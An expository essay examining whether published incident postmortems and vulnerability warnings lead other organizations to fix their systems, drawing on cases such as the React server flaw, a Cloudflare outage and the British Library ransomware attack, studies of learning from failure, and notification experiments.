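# Do Public Exploit Postmortems Change How Other Organizations Secure Their Systems?

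## Incident reports and what it means to act on one

An incident report is a written account that an organization publishes after a hack, a software flaw or an outage. Engineers usually call it a postmortem when it covers what happened, why, and what the organization will change. Software maintainers, cloud companies, public bodies, cryptocurrency projects and developers of AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software) all publish these reports, often saying they hope to help peers avoid the same failure. Peers are organizations that did not suffer the incident but run something similar enough to suffer it. Reading a report does not make a peer safer unless someone there changes a system. That change can be attributed to the report only if the peer would otherwise have made it later or not at all.

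### Three families of report

In a vulnerability notice, the maintainer of a product tells its users about a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use. The maintainer normally releases a patch, a software change that removes the weakness, at the same time. A notice can come before anyone has been attacked. In December 2025, the team behind React, a popular toolkit for building websites, published a notice about a flaw that let a stranger run code on a server without logging in (React, 2025). The flaw scored 10.0, the top of the standard severity scale. The team listed the vulnerable and fixed versions, named six other tools that depended on or included the vulnerable code, and told users whose React code does not run on a server that they were not affected. It held back the technical details until the fix had rolled out.

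The flaw also has a number, CVE-2025-55182. A CVE is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), it lets different parties be confident that they are discussing the same flaw. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes how a flaw gets its number. The finder applies to MITRE, the corporation that maintains the list, or to one of the vendors and research groups that can also assign numbers. Whichever body receives the application checks that the flaw qualifies and adds a short description, but it doesn't help anyone patch. NIST's staff then add a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products, which software can compare with an organization's inventory. They do this only for flaws that attackers are known to be using and for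 flaws in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical.

An exploit write-up reconstructs a successful attack on a piece of software, while a breach write-up traces an intruder's path through an organization. The British Library's 18-page *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) is a breach write-up about an October 2023 attack in which a criminal gang copied some 600 gigabytes of the Library's files and encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. Investigators found the first trace of the intruders on a server that outside suppliers and the Library's own administrators used for remote access. The server lacked multi-factor authentication, so users could log in with only a password. The Library thought it likely that this gap helped the attackers, but they had destroyed so much evidence that it could not be certain how they got in. In its *Statement on British Library's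 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), published thirteen months after the report, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said more definitely that the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked multi-factor authentication.

Outage reports cover failures that may not involve an attacker. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, failed for about 25 minutes for customers who account for roughly 28% of the web traffic it serves (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers had been trying to protect customers from the React flaw by gradually increasing how much of each incoming request the company's firewall holds for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off using a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. This triggered a coding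 error that had gone unnoticed for years, and the servers began to return error pages.

### How a report reaches its readers

The React notice followed the usual course of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and the details stay private until a fix exists or a deadline has passed. A researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported the flaw on November 29. By December 1 the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies to put temporary protections in place, and on December 3 it published the notice. CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, relayed the news a day later in *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025). Attackers read such notices too, and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that the first attempts to use the flaw came within hours of publication.

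Breach and outage reports generally begin as internal documents. According to *Public vs. Private incident postmortems*, a guide from the workplace software company Atlassian, the team responsible for the failed service writes the postmortem and one named person takes it through approval. A public version, if there is one, is usually a copy with the sensitive material removed, and the guide suggests that marketing or public relations staff help with the wording.

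That process suggests who the intended reader is. *The Multiple Audiences and Purposes of Post-Incident Reviews*, by Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies how companies handle incidents, argues that firms publish postmortems mainly to win customers' trust and write other versions to reassure management or satisfy a contract. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits with a study of internal documents in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. That study found that the most common postmortem template served largely to record that the organization had done something in response. On this view, peer organizations are not the main intended readers. The British Library is an exception, since it named "peer institutions and other organisations" as the readers it hoped to help.

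### Patch, pattern and warning

How a peer can act on a report depends on what the report contains. A patch is the simplest to act on. A firm running a vulnerable version of React could install the fixed version without understanding the flaw, provided it knew it was running React.

A pattern is a weakness that a peer has to look for in its own design. Other organizations cannot install Cloudflare's repair, but they can use its outage report to check whether they release new code in careful stages while sending configuration changes everywhere at once. Cloudflare planned to give configuration data the same staged release and health checks as code, and to have its systems fall back to a known good state when they meet a broken configuration file. A peer would have to work out how to apply either measure to its own systems. The British Library's report ends with sixteen lessons, which vary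 a good deal in how far a reader could act on them. For example, a peer can put multi-factor authentication on every internet-facing entry point and confirm that the work is finished, but it cannot do that with "Collaborate with sector peers."

A report can also simply warn that a risk is real. The British Library told other institutions with large collections that they probably shared its ageing systems, limited security spending and trouble hiring technical staff. That warning gives readers nothing to install and little to search for, but it may help a head of technology get a postponed project funded.

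One report can contain all three, though security may require publishing them separately. React's team released the patch immediately but withheld the details, so on the first day the notice gave a company that had written its own similar software little to check its code against.

The distinction also affects what researchers can measure. A patch usually changes a version number, which they can sometimes read from outside. A redesigned release process doesn't show up this way, and a warning may have no visible effect beyond a line in a budget. Researchers will therefore tend to measure peers' responses best when the response is a patch, which requires the least of the report's reader.

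### From publication to a safer peer

For a published report to make another organization's system safer, someone there must read the report, judge that it applies, find the weakness in their own system, change the system, and keep the change in place.

Even for patches, reading and judging the available information takes work. In *Keepers of the Machines*, Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019) surveyed 102 system administrators in the United States and interviewed 17 about how they handle software updates. Security advisories were the most common source of news, used by 78% of respondents, but the median respondent relied on five kinds of source because no single one covered everything. But five of the 17 interviewees said they got too much information, a lot of it about products they did not run.

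A weakness is harder to find when it is inside other software. A firm may have React's server code without having chosen it, because one of the six tools that depend on it includes it. If the weakness is a design pattern, there is no version number to look up, so someone who knows the system's design has to check for it.

An organization can know about a weakness and still be slow to fix it. The British Library recorded the missing authentication as a risk in 2020 but put off the work because of practicality, cost and disruption to other programmes. It later conceded that it had perhaps underestimated the consequences. After an outage on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare decided what to change and made the work its first priority. The changes were not all in place seventeen days later, when it had a similar but shorter outage. The company believes they would have helped prevent the impact of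 that second outage. If an organization takes this long after its own incident, we should not expect a peer with less reason to hurry to move faster.

Administrators also have reason to be cautious about installing updates. Of the 98 who answered Li and colleagues' question about this, 96 had encountered an update that caused problems. Many install updates on a few machines first and wait before updating the rest, which can delay updates to the most important machines by weeks or months.

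Keeping a system secure can take more than one patch. Eight days after the original notice, React (2025) announced two further flaws, which researchers had found while probing the first patch. That patch still blocked the original attack, but everyone who had installed it had to update again. Some of the new fixes were also incomplete, so users who had already installed those needed another update.

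Losses at successive steps multiply, and *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) estimates their combined effect. In its survey, 303 Dutch safety professionals, in industries such as chemicals, construction and transport, rated how well their own organizations handled four stages of learning from an incident. Of these, 65% said investigation went well, 60% said the same of planning a response, 51% of carrying it out, and 38% of checking afterwards whether it had worked. Multiplying these shares gives about 7.6%, which is the basis for the paper's conclusion that organizations use less than a tenth of what they could learn.

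The figure is unreliable because it rests on opinions and treats the share of satisfied respondents as the share of lessons that survive each stage. The multiplication also assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the next. If the same organizations did well throughout, as many as 38% could have succeeded at all four. The study also examined how organizations learn from their own incidents, and it cautions that the steps may differ when the incident happened elsewhere. Even so, a well-written report can achieve very little for peer organizations if a later step fails.

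### Counting only the changes that a report caused

Uptake is a change in a peer's system that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the report. It is hard to measure because some firms would have made the same change anyway. In an invented example, 1,000 firms have a weakness when a report about it appears, and 300 of them have fixed it a month later. If 200 of those would have fixed it that month without the report, because their software updates automatically, an audit was due, or a supplier called, then uptake is 100 firms, or 10% of those exposed.

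The 200 are hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same firms would have done without the report. The React case is a real example of this problem. According to Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025), an entry in the company's product changelog, a firewall rule that blocked this kind of attack went live on December 2, the day before the public notice. Some websites were therefore already better protected when the notice came out, and a researcher who counted protected sites a week later would have wrongly credited the notice with protecting them.

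A comparison group gives the best estimate of how many firms fixed a weakness because of a report. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms that receive the report fix the weakness within a month, and 200 of 1,000 similar firms that don't receive it do so in the same month. The difference of 100 estimates the uptake. Random assignment matters because firms that seek out incident reports are probably more diligent already. Larger groups also make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 firms in each group, the usual 95% margin of error puts the effect between about 6 and 14 percentage points. With 50 in each, the same rates would mean 15 fixes against 10, and the range would run from below zero to about 27 points. Word of mouth can also hide part of the effect. If 40 more firms in the comparison group fix the weakness because a colleague told them about the report, the measured difference shrinks to 60. If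 anyone can read the report for free, there may be no comparison group unaffected by it.

A before-and-after comparison needs no second group, but it assumes that nothing else changed. Suppose 80 firms fixed the weakness in the month before publication and 300 in the month after. If an automatic update went out in the same week as the report, the comparison would still attribute all 220 extra fixes to the report, more than double the true figure. The method is more convincing when the earlier rate was steady and the jump follows publication within hours or days. Even then, it measures the combined effect of the report and everything else around the incident, including press coverage and calls from suppliers.

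The length of the observation period matters with either method. If the comparison firms catch up by the third month, the final counts will be equal even though 100 firms will have spent less time exposed.

In a case report, one firm describes what it changed after reading a postmortem of another firm's incident. The report can show that such changes are possible, and sometimes which detail in the postmortem prompted them. It is stronger evidence when a dated record from the time cites the postmortem than when someone recalls the connection years later. A case report cannot show how common such changes are, and firms that read the same postmortem and did nothing seldom write about it.

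More precise figures are easy to find. BETSOL's *How to Run Blameless Postmortems to Foster a Culture of Learning*, a page from an IT services firm, credits mature postmortem practice with 50% fewer repeat incidents and 43% faster recovery, but cites no study for either figure. CloudSAFE's *From Chaos to Calm*, another vendor's page, also promises half as many repeat incidents, along with returns of 400 to 800% by the third year. Johal's *Data-Driven Opinion* cites an unnamed analysis of more than 1,200 engineering teams for a 40% reduction, which applies to all outages in the headline but only to recurring ones in the opening paragraph, and later gives the reduction in recurring outages as 62%. The following sections leave these figures out because they all concern the effect of a firm's own postmortems on its own later incidents, and would be weak evidence about other firms even if the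 data were available.

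## What theory and other industries suggest about learning from others' failures

Researchers outside computing have studied whether surgeons, airlines, railroads, banks and rocket launch organizations do better after someone else fails. These studies measure deaths and accidents rather than changes in procedure, and they rarely record who knew about which failure, so they cannot show directly whether anyone applied the lessons. Their advantage is that they use many years of data on failures that are hard to hide.

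### Surgeons and their colleagues

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, used records of 6,516 heart bypass operations that 71 Massachusetts surgeons performed between 1999 and 2009. The surgeons used a fairly new technique, operating on the heart while it was still beating. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. The researchers estimated how the odds of death varied with the number of earlier successes and failures, counted separately for the surgeon and for the other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for each patient's age and illnesses, for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and for the date, so that general progress in the technique would not be mistaken for learning.

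Surgeons did better as their colleagues' failures accumulated. By the paper's estimate, one standard deviation more failures among colleagues was associated with a 37.5% improvement in outcomes, or about 3.5% lower odds of death for each failure. Colleagues' successes made no measurable difference. By contrast, one standard deviation more of a surgeon's own successes was associated with a 46% improvement, while one standard deviation more of their own failures was associated with results that were 76% worse.

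KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, the psychology of how people account for events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on a lack of skill or effort. A surgeon who loses a patient may decide the patient was too ill to save, and change nothing. When a colleague loses one, the same surgeon is more likely to think the colleague made a mistake, which the surgeon can then study and avoid. The explanation is plausible, but the study had no data on what the surgeons thought, or even on what they knew of each other's operations. It also could not rule out that some surgeons' patients became riskier over time in ways the records missed.

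The finding about colleagues is statistically weak. Only about 3% of patients died, or roughly 200 people over ten years, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% lower odds of death per colleague's failure to very slightly higher odds. Researchers have also accused Gino of fabricating data in other studies, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors project collects her co-authors' accounts of where the data in their joint papers came from.

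The "others" in this study all worked in the same hospital. When KC and colleagues added failures at other hospitals to the analysis, they found no statistically significant effect, which they took as reassurance that no industry-wide trend was driving their main result. This is probably the paper's most relevant finding on whether organizations learn from each other's failures, and it is discouraging. It doesn't show that they never do, because the surgeons would probably have known about deaths in their own hospital but may not have heard about deaths elsewhere.

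### Airlines and railroads

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) tested whether airlines learn more from failures with varied causes, using 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories, and the researchers measured each event's variety as −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of its causes in each category. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. After allowing for an airline's size, age, profits and number of earlier events, a standard deviation more variety within its events over the previous three years went with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of about four.

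An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how this might work. A pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to put the covers back on two engines. Neither event explained the other, so the airline looked further and found that its pressure for on-time departures had contributed to both. If the same pilot error had happened twice, the airline might have stopped at blaming pilots.

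The study has much thinner evidence on learning from other airlines' failures than on learning from an airline's own. Airlines with varied fleets had fewer accidents and incidents as the industry gained experience, while airlines with more uniform fleets did not. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience as the total miles that all airlines had flown, which rises every year whether or not anyone crashes. They acknowledge that this measure also reflects better technology and changes in regulation.

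Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analyzed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it aspired to, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. A firm may therefore learn less from others' reports when its own record is close to its target.

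Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to the same industry and period and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. They learned through outside agencies that investigate accidents, recommend changes and write rules, and the agencies' recommendations contributed more than their analyses. If that holds elsewhere, an account of what went wrong is less useful to a peer than a statement of what to change. However, some of the learning came through regulation, and a railroad that obeys a new rule may have learned nothing from reading about the accident behind it. *No Firm Is an Island* similarly found that the rate at which large airlines worldwide learned from failure between 1981 and 2011 depended on how strong and active their outside monitors were.

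Kim and Miner (2007) found that US banks learned from the near-failures of other banks, which suggests that a near miss can be worth reporting. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and more from large failures than from small ones. KC and colleagues speculate that large failures may teach more because they get managers fired, so the people left to learn from them had watched someone else fail.

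### How random data can look like learning

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) shows that a common statistical method in this field can indicate learning where there is none. The method estimates how an organization's chance of failure depends on its total past successes and total past failures. Bennett and Snyder applied it to 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, and the results indicated that each failure made later failures less likely.

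The reason can be seen by grouping attempts by the number of failures before them. Each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because that failure moves the following attempt into the next group. The only failure in a group therefore comes when the count of successes is highest, so successes appear to make failure more likely. Since the overall failure rate is not rising, the calculation must offset this by making past failures appear to reduce the chance of another, which looks like learning. Running totals also drift in a way that distorts the standard significance test, which then gives false positives far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

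Bennett and Snyder then analyzed real data from US liver transplants. The usual method showed learning there too, but only about half as much as it showed when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. They also made a simpler comparison, checking whether the next patient at a center did better after a patient died within a day of surgery. Across some 111,600 transplants, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points *higher* after such a death, against a usual risk of a little over 1%. Deaths further back made no clear difference. This comparison covered only the previous ten transplants, about three months at the average interval, so it could miss a lesson that took a year to become a new procedure.

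Bennett and Snyder say the surgeon, airline, railroad and launch studies all use similar models, though they did not rerun them. The false result arises because the models use an organization's own outcomes both as the thing to explain and as part of the explanation. This is a serious problem for claims about learning from one's own failures, but a smaller one for the surgeons' response to their colleagues, because the models use colleagues' results only as part of the explanation. It also cannot account for the finding that surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it would push that estimate in the other direction.

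### Why readers dismiss a report

Publication gives peers an opportunity to learn. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, identifies motivation and ability as the other two conditions for learning. Cook and Woods (2006) described one way motivation disappears, which they called "distancing through differencing". Readers of an accident report focus on how the people, equipment and circumstances differ from their own, and conclude that it holds no lesson for them.

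Their example is a chemical fire at a high-technology manufacturing plant. Staff there knew that a similar fire had already happened at one of the company's plants in another country, but they had attributed it to differences between the two sites, including the supposed shortcomings of the workers abroad. A single case cannot show how common this habit is. But the plants had the same owner and similar processes, so one would expect staff at one to learn easily from the other.

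Distancing begins with the observer blaming the person who failed, which is also how KC and colleagues explain why surgeons learn from each other. The surgeon is supposed to respond by finding out what the mistake was, whereas the plant worker decides that the people who failed were careless and that he and his coworkers are not. Attribution theory does not predict which response a reader will have. One guess is that it depends on how close the reader feels to the victim. A surgeon would struggle to believe that a respected colleague at the same hospital is incompetent, but could easily believe it of a stranger at another hospital. That would fit the missing effect across hospitals, though so would surgeons simply not knowing what happened elsewhere.

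Readers can reasonably ignore a report if their organization differs in a way that would break the chain of events that led to the failure. React users who ran none of its code on a server, for example, were right to stop reading its notice. A small online shop differs from Cloudflare in size, customers and programming language, but none of that matters if the shop also sends configuration changes to every server at once. Readers can judge this only if the report explains the chain of events. If the only explanation is that an engineer made an error, readers will find it easiest to assume that their own engineers are better.

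### Why firms hold back useful detail

Firms can learn only from what their peers choose to publish, and the publisher pays for a report that mostly benefits others. Suppose firms A and B have each had an incident the other could learn from. A useful report costs its publisher 3 units, counting staff time, legal advice, lost customers and the help it gives attackers, and saves the other firm 5 units.

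| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| A stays silent | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Neither gains or loses |

Whatever B does, A is 3 units better off staying silent, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay silent and get nothing, although each would gain 2 if both published. The loss grows with the number of peers. If 100 firms could use A's report and one in ten acts on it, the report saves them 50 units in total, but A still loses 3 units by publishing.

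Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled this problem more fully in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, shared information lets each firm reach a given level of security at lower cost, so firms that share spend less on security and can still end up safer. Without some added incentive, though, each firm tries to use what the others share while withholding its own information. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modeled competing firms and found that sharing and security spending rise together. In their model, sharing is worth most to large firms and in industries where customers can easily switch between products. Because the two models predict opposite effects on spending, a firm that learns something from a peer's report could then spend either more or less on security.

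Yet many firms do publish, which the simple table cannot explain. One likely reason, given by Adaptive Capacity Labs, is that postmortems win customers' trust. If any public account earns its author 4 units of goodwill, a detailed report that costs 3 is worth publishing. But suppose a reassuring summary earns the same goodwill, costs only 1 and saves a peer 1. The firm then gains 3 from the summary and 1 from the detailed report, so it publishes the summary. If both firms do this, each ends up with 4 units, compared with 6 if both had published detailed reports. Goodwill can therefore lead firms to publish but still leave out details that their peers may need.

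Repeated dealings can also encourage sharing, because if A and B expect further incidents, each can threaten to stop sharing with a partner that stays silent. With the payoffs in the table, a firm that goes silent gets 5 once and then nothing, while one that keeps sharing gets 2 each time. Sharing therefore yields at least as much on average if the chance of another round is always at least 60%. The threat works only if members can shut out a firm that doesn't contribute. A closed industry group can do that, but it leaves everyone else uninformed. Anyone can read a postmortem on a public website, including firms that never share their own.

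### How far the comparison with software holds

US aviation has few operators and a public body that investigates them. Twelve large carriers accounted for 531 of the 1,346 events in Haunschild and Sullivan's data. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes a report on each accident and serious incident, whether or not the airline wants one, and aviation also has rules that protect people who report problems. In software, the organization that failed usually decides what to publish, and it may have thousands of peers that no one has listed. Software also mostly lacks the third parties that mattered so much to the railroads. That is a reason to expect less learning from software postmortems than from crash investigations.

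Airlines also fly the same models of aircraft, so a fault in one is a reason to inspect the others, though airlines don't always act on it. Haunschild and Sullivan recount that after the Air France Concorde crash in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. Two copies of the same version of React are identical, unlike two aging aircraft, so a patch should carry over better than almost any lesson in aviation. But the systems that companies build around such components differ widely, so a pattern carries over less well.

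These lessons can be specific to one company's systems. The ACM Queue study followed twelve engineers at one company for three months and found that they used incident documents largely to correct their understanding of their own systems. For instance, they discovered that one service still depended on another when everyone thought the link had been removed. An outsider could learn from this to check for forgotten dependencies, but would still have to find the ones in their own systems.

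The people who run these systems also have different stakes. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) contrasts aircraft accidents, which kill many people at once, are highly publicized and may kill the crew, with deaths in health care, which occur one patient at a time and usually without press coverage. Large outages are publicized like aircraft accidents, but engineers who ignore another company's postmortem aren't risking their lives. Many smaller breaches get little publicity, like deaths in health care.

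The largest difference between aviation and software is that attackers can use software reports to cause more failures. In the React case, attacks began within hours of the notice. Software companies therefore have a stronger reason than airlines to act quickly on a report, but publishers also have a stronger reason to leave out details that would help those companies act. Outage reports mostly don't create this conflict, so aviation is a better guide to them than to exploit write-ups. Attackers also make the results harder to measure. Total accidents should fall if every airline fixes a faulty part. But when every company closes the weakness described in a report, attackers may switch to another one, so the number of breaches can stay the same even though the report worked.

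## Experiments that told organizations about their weaknesses

Attackers can switch to another weakness, so security researchers judge a warning by whether the weakness gets fixed rather than by counting breaches. In a notification trial, they scan the internet for systems with a particular flaw, warn a random selection of the owners, and scan again to see who has fixed it. The other owners, who are warned later or not at all, are the comparison group. The studies of surgeons and airlines had no such group, so these trials give much stronger evidence of cause and effect. But they test private messages about a flaw the recipient has, which differ in important ways from public postmortems.

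### The Heartbleed trial

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. It let a stranger read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. The OpenSSL project announced the flaw and released a patch on April 7, 2014, and the news spread worldwide. Three weeks later, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues looked up contacts for those responsible for about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable, as they report in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. They split the contacts at random and emailed one half on April 28 and the other on May 7. Each email described the flaw, linked to a recovery guide and listed the recipient's own vulnerable servers.

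Within a day, 20.6% of the contacts in the first half had begun patching, against 10.8% of those still waiting for their email. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the email had caused about 127 extra contacts in every 1,000 to start patching, an increase of 47%. About two-thirds of the notified contacts who had started by then would therefore have done so anyway. Once the second half received their emails, they caught up, and both groups levelled off at around 57%.

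These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers counted a contact as having acted once a single server on its list was safe. The average list had more than 30 servers, so some contacts may have left most of theirs vulnerable.

Durumeric and colleagues also surveyed recipients who had sent friendly replies. All 17 who answered already knew about Heartbleed, and their organizations had already worked on it. When asked why some servers were still vulnerable, they most often said that they did not control those servers directly or that their own scans must have missed them. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the answers suggest that the email helped by pointing to particular machines, which no public account of Heartbleed could have done.

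### Flaws that owners could have learned about elsewhere

A warning should add less when owners have other ways to learn about a flaw or get it fixed. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that allows a rough test of this. One part covered 43,865 websites that ran WordPress, a popular publishing tool, in versions with known flaws and available patches. The other covered 925 heavily visited sites with flaws that the researchers had found themselves and that had no ready-made patch. In each part, four groups received warnings through different channels and a fifth received none.

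*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) reports the team's second trial, which covered more than 24,000 websites. Some had another pair of known WordPress flaws, and others had accidentally left their code repository, a store of the site's source code and its past versions, open to anyone who knew where to look. The table combines all the notified groups within each trial.

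| Weakness | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one | Difference in points | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 | 8 days |
| WordPress, first trial | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 | About a month |
| Newly discovered flaws | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 | About a month |
| WordPress, second trial | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 | Six weeks |
| Exposed code repositories | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11.1 | Six weeks |

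In both trials the warnings had little effect on WordPress sites, where many owners were updating anyway. In the first trial, 1,134 of the 8,773 sites in the comparison group moved to a newer version of WordPress that removed one of the flaws. The newly discovered flaws had no routine update to install, so almost nobody fixed them without a warning. That result was partly due to chance, because nine of the notified sites shared a faulty component from an outside supplier that no site in the comparison group had, and a single repair fixed all nine. Without those nine, the repair rate for notified sites would still have been about 11%.

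Neglect may also explain the WordPress results. By 2017 WordPress could update itself, so sites still running an old version may have had nobody looking after them. Stock and colleagues found some support for this among owners who had opened the detailed report about their site. Those who then fixed the flaw had gone an average of 60 days without updating the site's content, compared with 115 days for those who did not.

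Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) saw a similar contrast in *You've Got Vulnerability*, when they warned the operators of three kinds of system: industrial equipment reachable from the internet, servers whose firewalls left gaps under a newer internet addressing system, and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. After two weeks, the best version of the message had tripled the share of operators who had fixed something for the industrial equipment, and multiplied it by 2.4 for the firewall gaps. No version measurably helped with the servers used for flooding, whose operators had already received several rounds of warnings from other researchers. Even with the most successful message, at least 82% of recipients had fixed nothing.

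A report about a flaw that automatic updates will soon remove probably leads to few changes, even if many people read it. Reporting a weakness is more useful when other organizations would not otherwise discover it and can tell whether they have it.

### Reaching someone who can act

Most warnings never reached anyone who could act on them. According to *Hey, You Have a Problem*, recipients received only 2,064 of the 35,832 vulnerability reports (5.8%) in the first Stock trial. About 40% of the owners who read a report then fixed the problem. In 2025, *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* still treated finding reliable contacts for large numbers of affected organizations as an unsolved problem.

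The second trial shows where recipients dropped out. The researchers put an image in some of the emails to detect when they were opened. Of the 1,548 websites with exposed repositories in this group, at least 490 had a recipient who opened the email. Recipients at 129 of those also opened the detailed report, and 96 of the 129 fixed the problem. Another 87 owners fixed it after opening only the email, which suggests a short message was enough for some of them, though others would have fixed it anyway.

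Some emails never reached an inbox, so the recipients had no chance to judge them. The researchers recorded an opened email at only 10% of the sites that used Google's mail service, compared with 45% of those using Microsoft's and 37% of the rest, probably because Google's spam filter caught many of the messages. In the first round, 85% of emails to addresses beginning with "security@" bounced.

Sending warnings through an official body can make them more or less effective. Li, Durumeric and colleagues sent some of their findings to national computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to security problems within a country, and asked the US team to pass others on. After two days, 9.8% of operators with firewall gaps had acted when the researchers wrote to them directly and in detail, compared with 3.1% when the warning went through the national teams and 1.4% when it went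 through the US team. The US team's results were statistically indistinguishable from sending nothing. The researchers suspected that the US team had not forwarded the information, and one foreign team told them it had received nothing.

In the first Stock trial, by contrast, similar bodies achieved the highest fix rate for the newly discovered flaws, 16.8%. The researchers noticed that the German team was more likely to forward warnings and that hosting companies were more likely to act on them. For WordPress, writing to a site's registered owner worked best, raising the number of fixes by 13.8% relative to the comparison group. Generic addresses such as "info@" raised it by 7.7%, according to the corrected figures in Stock and colleagues' *Errata Slip*. No channel was significantly better than all the others, so these rankings are tentative. A more dependable conclusion is that an intermediary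 helps only if it forwards the warning.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, warned website owners about faults in how their sites encrypted connections. Some warnings came from Google, through a service that owners had signed up for, and others came from a university by ordinary email. Owners opened about 61% of Google's messages, and in a small survey they rated Google's messages as more trustworthy than the university's (5.3 out of 7 against 4.3). But a direct comparison found no significant difference in how many sites they fixed. After eight weeks, owners had fixed between 7% and 34% of the notified sites, depending on the fault. These rates were always less than 10 percentage points above the comparison group's.

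Paper letters may work better than email. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) found that they did in a trial with German website operators whose addresses the researchers had collected by hand. The second Stock trial also tried letters, phone calls and social media and found no clearly better channel. But it used them only for owners who had not responded to email, and those owners were probably the hardest to persuade.

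Governments now send such warnings too. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns organizations about exposed flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. It reported in 2024 that owners had patched, shielded or disconnected the vulnerable device after 852 (49%) of the 1,754 warnings it sent in 2023. The program had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many owners would have acted without a warning. In the Heartbleed trial, more than a quarter of contacts who received no warning began patching within eight days.

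### Detail, tone and reminders

Li, Durumeric and colleagues compared a brief message, a brief message with a link to more information, and a long message that explained how they had detected the problem and how to fix it. After two days the long message had produced about 56% more fixes than the brief ones. The gap then narrowed, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Only about 17% of those who received the link followed it, and at most 40% of visitors to the page fixed anything.

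More detailed warnings did not always work better. After their first trial, Stock and colleagues emailed the full details to the owners who had not yet been warned, and these emails worked less well than the earlier ones with links. The comparison is weak because the messages went out at different times. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* found that describing possible attacks in detail could make a warning less effective. Zeng and colleagues explained one fault through either its technical causes or the harm to the site's visitors, and detected no difference between the two.

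Tone and signs of authenticity also made little difference. In the second Stock trial, a friendly opening message with no technical content produced the lowest fix rate for exposed repositories, 20.4%. The rate was 25.8% for a plain technical email and 22.5% for the same email with a digital signature proving who had sent it. The researchers could not show that any one style beat all the others.

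The recipients in these trials already had the address of the affected system and, in most cases, a standard fix. A company checking its own release process against Cloudflare's outage report has neither, so the trials don't show that postmortems need little detail.

Reminders helped at most once. In the second Stock trial, notified owners of exposed repositories were 7 percentage points ahead of the comparison group after two weeks. The researchers then sent a reminder, and two weeks later the lead was 11 points. A second reminder added nothing. Li, Durumeric and colleagues waited a month before writing again to operators who had fixed nothing, and found no effect, probably because those who were going to act had already done so.

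### Giving owners a reason to act

Some owners understand a warning but decide the fix is not worth the trouble. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 WordPress site operators who had opened a report without fixing the flaw. Only 15 replied, and six said they did not think a fix was necessary, for instance because they planned to stop using WordPress.

The largest effect in this group of trials came from a message about legal liability. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) tested messages about a privacy misconfiguration that could put website owners in breach of data protection law. Across all versions, 56.6% of notified owners fixed it, compared with 9.2% of those who were not notified. The rate was 76.3% when a legal research group sent a letter presenting the fault as a compliance problem, and 33.9% when computer scientists sent an email presenting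 it as a privacy problem. Those two versions differ in sender, medium and argument, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of mentioning the law. Even the weaker version did better than most of the warnings in the other trials, so the fault may also have been easier to fix or the owners easier to reach.

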